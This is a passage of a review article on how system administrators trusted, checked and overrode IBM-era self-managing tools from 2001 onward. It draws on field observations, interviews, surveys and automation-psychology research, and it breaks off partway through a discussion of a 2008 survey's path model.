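# How system administrators have trusted, resisted and overridden self-managing tools: field evidence from 2001 to 2026

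## What self-managing tools promised, and how trust in them can be studied

System administrators configure, run and repair computer systems, such as a bank's databases or a retailer's web servers. A self-managing tool does part of this job. It monitors a system and changes it without a person ordering each change, for example by restarting a failed program or giving a busy database more memory. IBM drew the industry's attention to the idea in 2001. Since then, researchers have observed administrators at work, interviewed and surveyed them, and read their incident reports to learn how much they let such tools do. Much of the vocabulary in these studies comes from the psychology of automation, an older field that developed through research on cockpits and process plants.

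Administrators worry most about production systems, the live ones that customers use, rather than the copies used for testing. *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, 2004) draws on IBM's field studies to describe production systems that should never stop except in a maintenance window, a short period set aside for risky changes. Administrators can spend a week preparing a handful of commands to type during one window. Outside the windows, somebody is usually on call, carrying a phone or pager that goes off when a monitoring program detects a problem with a server.

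Administrators have to answer for serious failures. In *System Administrators in the Wild!*, a 2010 USENIX talk to administrators, IBM field researcher Eben Haber described the company's "crit-sit", in which IBM put the people responsible for a failing system in one room and told them to stay until they had solved the problem. One team the researchers followed needed more than eight weeks. If a self-managing tool makes a bad change at three in the morning, the administrator gets the call and has to explain and undo a change that no colleague made.

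### IBM's proposal

eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* previewed the launch in October 2001: Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, would call for systems that needed "little or no human interaction". Horn's manifesto, IBM's *autonomic computing*, rests on two arguments. One is about labour. Unfilled computing jobs in the United States ran to hundreds of thousands, Horn wrote, and some estimates put the number of workers the world might need within a decade at over 200 million. The other argument would hold even if companies could hire everyone they wanted. Connected systems call for decisions faster than any person can make them, so more administrators would not help.

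Horn took the name "autonomic computing" from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious attention. People would state goals, and the systems would do the rest, mostly out of sight. The last of his eight defining elements describes the system as "keeping its complexity hidden" from the user. One illustration shows an imaginary hosting company that has automated over 95 percent of its administration and keeps its administrators for exceptional cases. The figure is not based on any measurement.

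*The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), developed the proposal into a design with four properties. Self-configuration means that when someone adds a component to, say, an accounting system, the component registers itself and learns how the system is put together, and the other parts adjust to it. Self-optimisation is aimed at products such as large databases, which may have hundreds of settings that few people know how to tune. The system would continually experiment with its own settings and keep the ones that work.

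Their example of self-healing is a failed upgrade. The accounting system installs five new software modules, and within minutes automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately returns to the old version. A diagnostic program then combines the log files with a map of the dependencies between modules, identifies which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a software developer. For self-protection, the manifesto pointed to an existing "digital immune system" that detects suspicious code, sends it to a central laboratory and distributes a cure without the user noticing.

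In this design, a program called an autonomic manager monitors each component, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it. A person could in principle step in at any of these points, by reading the monitoring data, checking the analysis or approving the plan, or could leave every step to the program and only set the goals.

Kephart and Chess expected administrators to hand over control gradually. Automated functions would first collect information, then suggest actions, and eventually act on lower-level decisions as the technology improved and "our faith in them grows". This plan makes trust a condition of progress but leaves open how anyone would know that a tool deserved it. They also thought that self-management would greatly reduce human error, but that any mistakes people made in stating the goals would have much larger consequences and be very hard to trace.

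Products stayed near the middle of that path for some time. In *A DB2 That Manages Itself?*, IBM's Lohman (2004) invited an audience to imagine a database as self-controlled as a refrigerator, and listed the existing autonomic features of DB2, IBM's database: an index advisor, a configuration advisor and a health advisor. According to Haber's 2010 talk, IBM still sold no "autonomic systems", though it had improved and automated many parts of its products. Researchers studying administrators' trust in self-managing tools during those years therefore mostly had to study consoles, monitors and scripts, and extrapolate to the tools IBM had promised.

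### What automation leaves to people

The standard objection to self-managing tools predates the proposal to build them. It comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about process plants and takes some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

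Operators struggle to take over from automation because their skills fade. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it by acting and seeing the result, which the automation has stopped them doing. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm has no time to do that. Yet taking over requires more skill than an ordinary day because something is already wrong.

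Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can pay useful attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more variables, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

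Bainbridge's points about memory and practice seem to apply well to data centres, but her point about hand control hardly does, since administrators do not operate valves. She also remarks that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is out of control. A self-healing tool that restarts a leaking program every hour would hide the leak in this way. However, Bainbridge reasoned from plants, cockpits and laboratory studies, so evidence from administrators is needed to show that they lose skill in the same way.

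To take over, a person needs situation awareness, which Barrett and colleagues define by three questions that they credit to a 1989 report on airliner cockpits by E. L. Wiener: What is it doing? Why is it doing that? What will it do next? In the failed upgrade, an administrator who finds the accounting system running last week's version can see what it is doing. But she cannot tell why without a record of the tests, and she does not know whether it will try the same upgrade again tonight. An automation surprise is an automatic action that the responsible person did not expect or cannot explain, which means that person could not answer at least one of these questions.

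### Trust, reliance and override

An administrator who leaves a tool switched on does not necessarily trust it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-used review, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, which here means leaving the tool to act or acting on what it reports. Trust contributes to an intention to rely on the tool, which may lead to reliance, but circumstances can interfere along the way. Someone may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, an administrator with thousands of servers might leave a tool she doubts running because she cannot do the work by hand.

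Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that level and leads people to rely on a tool where they should not, while distrust falls below it. Lee and See add that trust can range from trust in one function or mode to trust in the whole system. An administrator with well-calibrated trust might let a tool restart web servers but never let it touch a database, so she would find it hard to answer a survey question about trusting "automation".

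Disuse is the failure to use automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley set out the term in 1997, describing it as neglect or underuse. They named false alarms as a common cause, often because whoever set the alarm's threshold ignored how rare the fault was. Suppose a monitor catches nearly every fault and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy checks. If one check in 1,000 meets a real fault, the administrator gets about ten false alarms for each true one, even though the monitor is right 99 percent of the time. If a tool would have made things worse, leaving it off was good judgement, so a researcher who uses the word "disuse" has to show that the tool would have helped.

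Override means reversing, blocking or switching off an automatic action. It falls within what Parasuraman and Riley call "use", which includes voluntarily disengaging automation as well as activating it. Override need not come from distrust, and Bainbridge gives two examples in which it did not follow a machine failure. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She linked this to the importance of skill to people whose job had become both boring and very responsible. She also quotes a 1972 observation that people let a computer do most of the assignment work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

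### A fact, a recommendation and a permission

A tool can report that a disk is 90 percent full, recommend deleting old log files, or delete them itself. Studies of administrators often use the word "trust" for all three, though an administrator might well accept the report and reject the advice.

Whether administrators believe a tool's reports depends on how accurately it displays information. One administrator told Barrett and colleagues that he preferred typed commands to graphical consoles because the commands seemed the most "truthful" and the consoles did not update as often. He was complaining about stale information, so his preference should not be counted as resistance to automation.

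In advisory mode, a compromise between manual work and full automation, a tool recommends and a person decides. The person must either accept the reasoning behind a recommendation or check it, and checking takes effort. Bainbridge reports a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

Giving a tool permission to act changes who makes each change and when. An administrator could agree with every recommendation and still withhold permission because changes must wait for the maintenance window or because her employer wants a named person to approve them. Permission may also come from a manager who never looks at the tool. Barrett and colleagues suggested that vendors introduce automation as recommendations first and make it automatic once administrators feel comfortable applying them. The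 proposal is sensible and close to the path Kephart and Chess had sketched, but field evidence is needed to show whether comfort with advice leads to permission to act.

### Five kinds of evidence

Trust leaves no direct trace, and each way of looking for it misses something.

Observation shows what people do, including habits they would never think to mention. Haber acknowledged that it takes a great deal of time and labour and covers few people and few days, though everything the researcher sees is real. An observer can record that an administrator checked a tool's output by hand, but it is harder to see whether she did so out of distrust or because a procedure required it. A rare failure may also not happen during the visit.

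Interviews can show why administrators made a decision, but they depend on memory, and people asked to explain a decision tend to remember it as tidier than it was. Surveys reach many more people and can show how common an opinion is, but their questions are fixed in advance. If a questionnaire does not ask separately about believing what a tool displays and allowing it to act, researchers cannot separate the two afterwards, however many people respond. Surveys also measure stated attitudes, which, according to Lee and See, may differ from reliance.

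Usage records can show how many systems, out of thousands, have a feature switched on and when somebody switched it off, which is solid evidence of reliance. But a default setting that nobody looked at produces the same record as a considered decision to leave the tool alone.

Incident reports, the accounts that organisations write after failures, cover the rare and stressful moments that Bainbridge worried about, when people have to take over from automation. They are a selected sample and leave out the times when the automation worked, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it, because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and people disagree about where an error began. The most convincing evidence would combine two kinds, such as a record that a feature was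 off and an interview with the person who turned it off.

### Three claims to test

One common claim is that administrators would rather see what a system is doing than have it handle the work for them. Haber offered a conditional version, that computing has moved people up to more abstract controls only where the "black box" was completely reliable or at least partly transparent. On that reading, people want visibility because the tool is unreliable, and they should want it less as the tool improves. A test of either version has to make administrators give something up for visibility, since hardly anyone would say no if simply asked whether they like it. Bainbridge pointed out a real trade-off, which is that a computer may have to decide more slowly and by less efficient methods if a person must be able to follow its decisions in detail.

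A second claim is that administrators switch automation off after a surprise. To support this, a study needs to show that a feature was on, that it did something unexpected, and that somebody then turned it off. It also needs to count the surprises after which everyone left the feature running. It should record whether administrators turned off the whole tool or one function, and for how long.

Administrators also use workarounds, which are home-made scripts, records and procedures that replace a supplied tool or get around it. Nobody doubts that these are common, but their meaning is disputed. Barrett and colleagues warned that such scripts might be mistaken for proof that the supplied tools are inadequate, when customised tools are a normal part of the work and no designer can foresee every need. A script is also itself automation, and the person who wrote it is often the one called when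 it fails. To count a script as evidence of distrust, a researcher would have to show that the administrator knew a supplied tool could do the job and chose not to use it.

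## Watching administrators at work in data centres, 2001 to 2004

When IBM proposed to automate system administration, researchers who study how people use computers had published very little about the job. Haber said in his USENIX talk that nobody can automate something without knowing what it is. In the years after the announcement, he and other researchers at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California went into data centres to find out what the job involved.

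### Twenty-five days in service centres

The team made six visits to large service centres in Colorado, New York, Connecticut and North Carolina, each lasting three to five days. Two researchers usually followed one administrator for a day, at the desk and in meetings. One took notes while the other filmed. They asked the administrator to think aloud and went back over unclear points at the end of the day. Over 25 days they watched 12 administrators and recorded about 200 hours of video.

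They also held 12 interviews, surveyed 16 web administrators in mid-2002, and later surveyed 101 administrators found through mailing lists, newsgroups and user groups. Members of the team later analysed survey answers from about 100 administrators to see what made them trust a tool. One administrator kept a diary for ten months, noting five to ten activities a day. Meetings made up 23 percent of his entries, planning 21 percent, maintenance 19 percent, troubleshooting 11 percent, installation 8 percent and testing 6 percent. These are shares of entries, not hours, and they describe one man's job. IBM wanted its self-managing systems to take over mainly maintenance, repair and installation, which made up 38 percent of his entries.

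The large sites kept several copies of a system so that people could make mistakes safely. Administrators could try anything in a sandbox, which held no data. A test system held sample data, and a staging server replicated the production system exactly. Very few people were allowed to work on the production system. A serious failure there could cost a great deal of revenue and get an administrator fired.

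The researchers eventually made 16 visits. They chose to write up breakdowns because those seemed to need attention most urgently, so it is impossible to tell from their cases how often the tools worked well. They watched mainly database and web specialists in teams of 5 to 12, and they acknowledged that a lone administrator running everything in a small business is in a different situation. They also worked for IBM, which was promoting autonomic computing, and did the studies to help design it. That seems to have done little to soften their criticism, which included criticism of IBM's own products, but it probably shaped what they looked for.

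### A missing semicolon

A database administrator whom the researchers call Christine had to move some tables to a different file system on a production server to free disk space. She had never done this, but her colleague Mike had, and he had kept his notes and scripts. He sat beside her and checked each step while they rehearsed on three test servers. Between rehearsals, Christine used a text editor to change details in the scripts, such as the server names.

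In the last rehearsal one script produced errors because she had accidentally deleted a semicolon between two commands while editing it. They stopped the script by hand, but several commands had already run, and they wrongly concluded that it had created a faulty table. The script had created no table, so the database returned errors when they tried to delete it. They thought they had typed the delete command wrongly, so they looked up the documentation and tried many other commands, some of them risky, before they realised that there was nothing to delete. Barrett and colleagues report that it took more than an hour to get the system back to its starting point.

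The rehearsal confined the mistake to a test server, but it also helped cause it, because the script had to be edited by hand again for each new server. The database tools could not check a script's syntax without running it, and the vendor's graphical tools could not repeat a set of actions on another machine. A dry run, which shows what a script would change without changing anything, would probably have exposed the error.

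Mike's notes included an instruction to check that the tables had been created properly, but no explanation of how to do so. When the researchers asked about this, the administrators said that errors were where they got to "show their stuff". They clearly took some pride in recovering from trouble. But their checking was weakest during recovery, because they investigated the delete command without checking whether the table existed.

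Here the command line, where people type instructions as text, gave Christine a poorer view than a graphical console would have. A console would probably have required her to click on the table's icon, and there would have been no icon. But Haber mentions that the databases these administrators managed had 25,000 tables with eight-character names. The administrators always copied the names from a document instead of typing them, and a screen with 25,000 icons would not have been much easier to use.

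### One minute to cancel a backup

Another database administrator, Jeanette, needed to back up a production database while customers were using it. She and her colleague Bob started such jobs through crontab, a Unix facility that runs listed commands at set times. Crontab is meant for regular chores, but a job started this way keeps running after the administrator closes the terminal session. Their crontab file held the commands they used often, each with a mark that made the computer ignore the line. To run one, Jeanette removed the mark, set the time to one minute ahead and saved the file.

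As soon as Jeanette saved the file, she saw that she had activated the wrong line and scheduled an offline backup, which would shut the database down. The two commands were close together in the file and differed by one character, and she and Bob had been discussing an offline backup as she worked. She reopened the file, removed the command and saved it again within the minute. Then she ran several commands to list the active processes and, at Bob's suggestion, checked the server logs, and found that the backup had not begun. She said that she usually allowed more than a minute, to leave time to catch this kind of error.

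Haber first thought that using crontab as a control panel was crazy. On reflection he liked it better, because the site's common commands were laid out ready for use and the delay before a command ran let the administrator correct a mistake. He noted that very few graphical tools give people time to change their minds after they start an operation.

The one-minute delay gave Jeanette a chance to override an automatic action that she had ordered herself. It worked because she noticed her mistake without any warning that the command would stop a database in use. A self-managing tool that acts as soon as it detects a problem would remove that minute unless its designers built in a delay. With such a delay, the administrator would also need a notice of what was about to happen, since she would not have just typed the command.

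The two database cases may not be independent evidence. In his talk, Haber calls the people in the backup story Christine and Mike and places the scene on the day before the maintenance window for a table move, so both stories may well come from the same two colleagues preparing one change.

### Seven people and one command line

The longest case concerns George, who had been a web administrator for three years. A customer wanted a second web server, which would sit outside the company's firewall and use an authentication server inside it. The two servers would exchange data through numbered ports, and the firewall had a rule for each port that set which way traffic could go. George had asked the network team to open port 7137 for traffic coming in from the new web server and port 7236 for traffic going out to it.

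The command that created the web server required an "internal port". George assumed this meant the port for incoming traffic and typed 7137. It was actually the port on which the new web server would listen for messages from the authentication server. The authentication server therefore tried to send messages out through a port that the firewall had opened only for incoming traffic. The software tested the connection in only one direction, so the command appeared to succeed. George got an error at the next step, when he configured the authentication server, and the message did not identify which of the three servers could not be reached.

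Over the next hours seven people advised George, among them his manager, his office mate, the system's architect, a support engineer and a software developer. For most of that time only George had access to the machines, so the others relied on what he told them. Maglio, Kandogan and Haber (2003), in *Distributed Cognition and Joint Activity in Collaborative Problem Solving*, used the video to follow how information passed between them. An hour and 46 minutes in, the support engineer asked the right question, which ports were listening, but mistyped one of the numbers. George displayed the list, read out 7137 and 7234, and muttered "This is the problem!" Then he decided it was fine after all and reported only 7234.

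The engineer then asked whether George had the manual. George was appalled that a support engineer should need it. In *Distributed Cognition and Joint Activity in Computer-System Administration*, a later version of the analysis, Maglio, Kandogan and Haber suggest that the engineer may only have wanted to confirm something he already believed. They also report that George had expected little from the call, because in his experience technical support told people to reinstall the software for most problems. Some minutes later the engineer pointed out where to change the port. George said aloud that the engineer was useless and stopped replying.

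The engineer correctly pointed George to the fault, but George dismissed the advice because of past disappointments and one question that sounded ignorant. He trusted the advice less than it deserved, and he had no easy way to tell. If the engineer had been a program, this would be a clear case of disuse.

Ted, a colleague in the next office who had his own access to the machines, found the solution. He read the configuration file and told George by instant message to use port 7236. George insisted that he had done nothing wrong, and Ted eventually typed "DO IT!" On the phone, Ted said "Trust me" twice without success. George gave in after Ted told him that they had both misunderstood how the software worked, and that all web servers used port 7135 to send messages in. Maglio and colleagues conclude that Ted had to correct George's idea of the system before George would accept any argument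 about settings.

That reading is plausible, but several things changed at about the same time. The two men had switched from text to speech, which the researchers also think mattered, and a developer of the software had suggested the same cause. George later explained the repair to the architect in such a muddled way that he seems not to have fully understood it. So he did act on advice he could not fully check, from a close colleague who had looked at the machines himself and admitted to sharing the mistake.

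The team timed the episode and found that George spent 90 percent of it communicating with people: 44 percent on the phone, 23 percent by instant message and 22 percent face to face (the parts add up to 89 because of rounding). He spent 6 percent at the command line and 3 percent in a web browser. More than a fifth of the communication was about how to communicate, such as asking for an email address. Haber, Kandogan and Maglio later reanalysed the session in 30-second slices for *Collaboration in System Administration* and got 91 percent. They cautioned that other troubleshooting sessions were less extreme.

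Barrett and colleagues thought that a simple drawing of the whole configuration would have saved hours. Perhaps it would have, but a drawing by George would have repeated his misunderstanding. According to Haber's USENIX talk, the researchers produced the correct picture only after studying the video and the manuals. A diagram that software generated from the actual settings might have helped, as Ted did, because it would not have depended on what George believed.

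### Believing a script and doubting a light

The researchers saw a number of cases in which a graphical console displayed a "running" light although the program behind the light had crashed. The console shows the results of a monitoring program that checks the server. If the monitoring program crashes, the console may keep showing the last good result, and the administrator cannot tell from the light whether the server is healthy or is no longer being checked.

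Administrators who wrote their own scripts used ps, a standard Unix command that lists the processes currently running on a machine. They knew what the command checked and when. A frozen web server can still appear in the list even though it answers no requests, but an administrator who built the check knows this and can add a second test.

The administrators in these cases therefore had good reason for their distrust. But what they distrusted was a report, so we can infer little about whether they would have let a reliable tool restart the server.

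The team suggested that administrators trust the tools they build because they know how those tools work, but this can explain only part of what the team saw. At one site, a database administrator had written scripts that collected data from many databases, published status pages and raised alarms. Others across the organisation used the scripts, but only he maintained them. His colleagues relied on him much as they would have relied on a vendor, except that they could walk over and ask him questions. Most of the administrators in the study had neither the time nor the skill to build anything similar.

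Home-made tools were not especially safe either. Christine's broken script and Jeanette's crontab file were both made in-house. Most of the scripts did one job with hard-coded values, and they printed so much output for every command that people could easily miss an error.

Administrators also liked the command line for reasons other than accuracy. One explained that production Unix servers often had no graphics hardware and that firewalls blocked graphical sessions. Typed commands let people keep several tasks open at once and look back at what they had done. Above all, they could put commands into scripts, which matters to someone with hundreds of servers. One administrator, who wanted more automation than the console offered, complained that vendors of graphical tools seemed to expect each person to look after "a handful of machines".

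### How self-management could make the job harder

No tool in these cases changed a production system autonomously, so Barrett and colleagues also drew on older research into automation. They argued that self-management might make it harder for administrators to rehearse changes, keep track of what a system is doing, and switch between tasks.

An administrator who types commands can mistype one, skip a step or misread the output. If she sets a goal instead, the system may also act on a different meaning from the one she intended. If she asks for faster web pages, for example, it might take memory from the overnight invoicing job and slow that down. Even a well-stated goal could have side effects, because one autonomic manager would control many components at once and its adjustments to them might combine badly. Testing beforehand is also less informative, because a system that chooses its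 actions according to the current load may do one thing in the test and another in production, whereas Christine's script would attempt the same steps wherever it ran.

The paper's first remedy is to make it easy to build test copies and verify that they still match the production system. Since no copy is perfect, administrators would need several, along with ways to write their own tests. The team later found that test copies can fall well short. In the crit-sit that *Collaboration in System Administration* describes, the experts could not reproduce an intermittent failure on any test system, and switching on detailed logging made the production system too slow to use.

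The second remedy is undo. If Christine could have quickly reversed the half-finished script, she would have lost minutes instead of an hour. Some commands reorganise so much data that they are very hard to reverse, and the authors wanted the tool to warn administrators of this beforehand. Both remedies follow fairly directly from what the team observed. The proposal to start with recommendations and automate them later has less evidence behind it. It comes from Thomas Sheridan's work on degrees of automation, and the paper describes no administrator who grew comfortable with a tool's advice and then let the tool act on its own.

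The authors, discussing situation awareness, repeated a warning familiar from Bainbridge that automation reduces work on quiet days and adds to it in a crisis. They borrowed an example of how little people may know about their own safeguards, in which an operator reformatted a disk that held a database backup, assuming that a second backup existed. The second one had failed long before, and nobody had repaired it. The main database crashed during the reformatting, and the organisation lost a significant amount of data.

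The warning needs some adjusting for data centres, because the researchers rarely saw anyone watch a console continuously. Administrators mostly reacted when something failed. They therefore had little continuous monitoring to lose, though they might still lose the knowledge that comes from making changes by hand. They also didn't claim to understand everything they ran. One said that if running the system required understanding all of it, "we are lost". Barrett and colleagues accepted this and thought that demanding constant vigilance would defeat the purpose of autonomic computing. They asked for a display that gives people a sufficient picture of normal operation and lets them see progressively more detail about one part when something goes wrong.

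Multitasking already caused administrators trouble. One group joked about an award for whoever had most recently typed a command into the wrong console. A database administrator in the middle of a critical job was afraid of mixing it up with a simple task on a test system, so she sent a colleague to another office to do the simple task. In three troubleshooting episodes, people spent about a quarter of their time on diversions, such as finding the person who could grant access to a machine.

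Autonomic systems could add to this in two ways. An administrator who managed a whole application would have to move between its network, storage, database and web server, which separate teams had previously managed. Autonomic managers would also have managers of their own, so she might have to search several layers to find which one had caused a change. The authors recommended consoles that keep several views open at once and clearly show which system each one controls. They said less about authority. George had to ask the network team to change the firewall, so a tool that set up his web server from end to end would have needed a permission he lacked.

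Russell, Maglio and colleagues at IBM had raised some of these concerns a year earlier in *Dealing with Ghosts* (2003). They wrote that no one imagined excluding people entirely from autonomic computing. They asked how users would understand what such a system was trying to do, and expected that people would need to be able to review, revise and alter its actions. That expectation concerns design, and because Maglio worked on both papers, their agreement is not independent support.

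The field cases show that each of those abilities depends on certain conditions. Jeanette could alter an action because she had a minute to do it. George reviewed the list of ports for as long as he liked, but he still drew the wrong conclusion because he had the direction of the traffic wrong. An autonomic system that only displayed its settings would not have corrected his mistake.

### The first autonomic features in WebSphere

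Barrett and colleagues ended by discussing IBM's WebSphere Application Server, which runs Java web applications. One of the four, John Bailey, worked in the WebSphere group. The product's latest console put all the application servers into one browser-based view, where earlier releases had used different consoles for different editions and machines. Its wizards, which lead the user through a complex task in steps, now displayed all the steps at once. But they had a serious defect for people interrupted as often as George was. If an administrator switched to another task in the console, or the session timed out, the wizard discarded the completed steps.

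Two features were labelled autonomic. The Performance Advisor collected performance data from a system in a test environment, analysed it and suggested changes. Administrators had previously collected this data by hand. The Log and Trace Analyzer imported activity logs from application servers, web servers and databases, and let administrators match events across logs. It could also compare log entries with a symptom database, which held causes that people had found in earlier investigations.

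The Performance Advisor made recommendations and the Log and Trace Analyzer helped people find out what had happened, but neither feature changed a production system. A tool like the Log and Trace Analyzer might have helped George, who was jumping between the logs of several machines, although it could hardly have explained what "internal port" meant. The paper reports no trial of either feature with administrators, so their acceptance was hoped for but untested.

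The authors expected that WebSphere would later act by itself, and warned that this could alienate "the very ones who are responsible" for keeping the systems working. IBM's database group was also automating gradually. A conference tutorial by IBM (2004) described a rollout over several releases of DB2, in which database administrators would keep the final decision while they came to trust the product. Complete automation was the longer-term goal.

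## Surveys and experiments on what makes administrators trust a tool, 2001 to 2019

IBM's plan for DB2 depended on database administrators coming to trust it, but the field studies could not show how common distrust was or what caused it. Between 2000 and 2018, several groups of researchers studied such questions among larger numbers of administrators, mostly through online surveys. Nearly all their questions were about tools that people operate themselves, such as consoles and typed commands. One experiment and one prototype dealt with software that reaches its own conclusions, and the experiment's participants were students.

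### How well administrators think they know their systems

For *A Survey of System Administrator Mental Models and Situation Awareness* (2001), Hrebec and Stiber posted eight questions for administrators to 12 internet newsgroups in May 2000, more than a year before IBM's announcement, and 54 people replied. When asked what percentage of their own system they had a complete mental picture of, they answered 77 percent on average.

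That number is hard to interpret, because nobody tested the respondents and people are poor judges of how much they have never come across. George, who lost hours because he misunderstood the words "internal port", might well have rated his own understanding highly beforehand. Hrebec and Stiber focused on the missing 23 percent and remarked that a mechanic with such a gap would be considered unqualified. Velasquez and Weisband (2008), in *Work Practices of System Administrators*, later cited the survey as finding that administrators report a "poor understanding" of their systems, which seems harsh.

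Survey respondents credited 49 percent of what they knew to hands-on experience, 25 percent to their own reading, 12 percent to colleagues and 13 percent to courses and formal education. Bainbridge had argued that operators lose skill when automation takes away their practice. If administrators learn half of what they know by doing the job, they could lose a good deal of skill this way, though the survey could not show that they do. Respondents who claimed to know more also credited more of their knowledge to hands-on experience, but Hrebec and Stiber acknowledged that this might be self-congratulation.

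When respondents met a problem they did not know how to fix, they searched the web and newsgroups 43 percent of the time, experimented 37 percent of the time, asked people they knew 25 percent of the time and used the manufacturer's diagnostic tools 10 percent of the time. (The figures total more than 100 percent because respondents could try several approaches to one problem.) The respondents read newsgroups, so they were likely to report consulting them, but the low use of supplied tools is harder to explain. It does not necessarily mean distrust. Hrebec and Stiber suggested that the tools might cost too much or take too long, and that some administrators may welcome a strange fault as a chance to learn.

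Hrebec and Stiber also discussed automation, drawing on aviation research and everyday comparisons rather than their survey. A driver copes with a skid better than a passenger who is suddenly handed the wheel, because the driver has been responding to the road all along. Lifts, by contrast, no longer need a trained operator. The early automatic ones made mistakes, so operators stayed on to override them until the machinery became reliable, and today's passengers don't need to know how a lift works. The lift example is close to Haber's version of the visibility claim, in which people accept a black box once it is dependable enough. Hrebec and Stiber thought that some simple, predictable networks were already like lifts, but that systems which kept growing and changing were not.

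### Trust from evidence and trust from feeling

Researchers who study trust between colleagues distinguish two grounds for it. Cognition-based trust comes from evidence of competence, as when an administrator lets a colleague work on the production database because he has done careful work for years. Affective trust comes from an emotional bond, such as friendship or a belief that the colleague cares what happens to her. She might have affective trust in a colleague and still not let him work on the database.

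Takayama and Kandogan (2006), in *Trust as an underlying factor of system administrator interface choice*, applied the distinction to tools. The IBM field team wanted to know whether trust mattered to administrators beyond the sites it had visited. *Studying Reactive, Risky, Complex, Long-Spanning, and Collaborative Work* (Kandogan, Haber and colleagues, 2009) describes the survey. About 100 administrators, recruited through newsgroups and professional organisations, compared the command-line and graphical tools they regularly used. They rated the tools' speed, ease of use, reliability, robustness, accuracy, trustworthiness and likeability. They also answered questions about cognition-based trust and monitoring behaviour (how closely someone checks up on the other party), modelled on McAllister's questionnaire about relationships between people at work.

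Respondents rated command lines significantly higher for trustworthiness, reliability, robustness, accuracy and speed. That list does not include ease of use or likeability, so administrators seem to have trusted command lines more without necessarily finding them easier to use or liking them more. Kandogan and colleagues concluded that cognition-based trust played a major role and that feelings did not.

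That is plausible, but the survey was a weak test of it. The McAllister questions, as Kandogan and colleagues describe them, measured cognition-based trust and monitoring but not affective trust, and the most obvious measure of feeling was the likeability rating. Some respondents certainly had feelings about the matter. One wrote "Please NO MORE GUI!" (graphical user interface) and added that people who needed one were not qualified for the work, which sounds more like professional pride than a judgment about accuracy.

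George's case fits the conclusion better, because he gave way to Ted's explanation after "Trust me" had failed.

If trust in tools is mostly cognition-based, administrators need a record of the tool being right, and a friendlier console will not earn their trust. A tool can build that record in advisory mode, because people can compare each recommendation with what happens next. This gives some support to Barrett and colleagues' idea of introducing automation as recommendations. But the record covers only the conditions that came up during the trial, which may not include the rare ones that administrators have most reason to worry about.

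### How administrators pick and check their tools

Velasquez and Weisband wanted to know why administrators use one tool and not another. They spent two days shadowing a senior administrator they call Steve, who worked in the research division of a large company and shared responsibility for hundreds of servers. They also held three interviews with people at a large services company and three with people at a university. They took notes by hand because privacy and security concerns ruled out recording. Finally, they read 29 earlier studies and listed every tool characteristic that a study had described as useful or missing.

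After each attempted repair, Steve typed a command to check the system's state, and occasionally he read the logs. Another participant finished a task in a graphical tool and then confirmed the result from the command line, because he worried that the graphical tool might be showing cached information, a stored copy that may be out of date. Some administrators had used tools that reported the wrong figures for input and output, which they discovered only after noticing discrepancies and spending a long time investigating.

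These complaints closely resemble the one about the "running" light that stayed on after a crash. They may not be wholly independent of it, because Velasquez had joined IBM by the time the paper appeared and the review included IBM's field studies.

Steve said he would use whatever got him what he needed fastest, and he was not attached to the command line as such. He liked a graphical tool for reports on how heavily people were using the system because he could take them in quickly. One administrator typed five commands because he wanted to see "everything", then opened the graphical tool he had just avoided to get a better overall picture of the same data.

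One administrator, asked about reliability, said "if it doesn't work once, it's out", and that he would find another tool for the job. Taken literally, this rule would give a tool that works 99 times in 100 only a 37 percent chance of lasting through its first hundred uses. Administrators seem to have been more tolerant in practice. One kept using his favourite graphical tool even though it sometimes hung during complex tasks and took so long to start that he rarely closed it.

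The remark is the closest any of these studies comes to the claim that administrators switch automation off after a surprise. But it is one person's description of his own habits, and it concerns tools he could replace. A feature inside the database that the company's applications depend on is much harder to replace.

Many of the administrators preferred a tool because they had used it for a long time, or because they or a respected colleague had written it. When Velasquez and Weisband asked them to elaborate, they spoke of confidence and trust. Long use is mostly a cognition-based reason for trust, since it gives a person years of results to judge by. Knowing the programmer is harder to classify, because it may mean respect for someone's skill or just loyalty to a friend.

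### Which qualities predict a good opinion of a tool

Velasquez and Weisband listed 14 characteristics but had no evidence about which of them mattered. To find out, Velasquez, Weisband and Durcikova surveyed 125 administrators for *Designing Tools for System Administrators* (2008), recruiting them mainly through the message boards of professional associations. The respondents had worked in the job for 12 years on average, and each answered the questions about the tool they used most.

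The researchers analysed the answers with a path model, specifying beforehand which opinions should influence which others and then estimating the strength of each link. In this model, ratings of particular attributes influence broader judgements of the quality of the tool's information and of the tool as a system. These judgements lead to satisfaction with the information and with the system. Satisfaction affects how useful and how easy to use the tool seems, and these two perceptions determine the administrator's attitude towards using it.

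Each link in the model has a coefficient, and the one from accuracy to information quality is 0.58. If one administrator rates her tool's accuracy one standard deviation higher than another does, and their ratings are otherwise identical, the model predicts that she will rate its information quality 0.58 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the average.

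Four attributes had statistically significant coefficients: accuracy, verification, reliability and credibility. Accuracy is the user's perception that the information is correct. Verification is information about the outcomes of earlier actions, such as confirmation that an installation finished properly. A log of typed commands does not provide this because it doesn't show whether they worked. Reliability is dependable operation. Credibility is the closest of the four to trust, and Velasquez and colleagues linked it to Takayama and Kandogan's findings.

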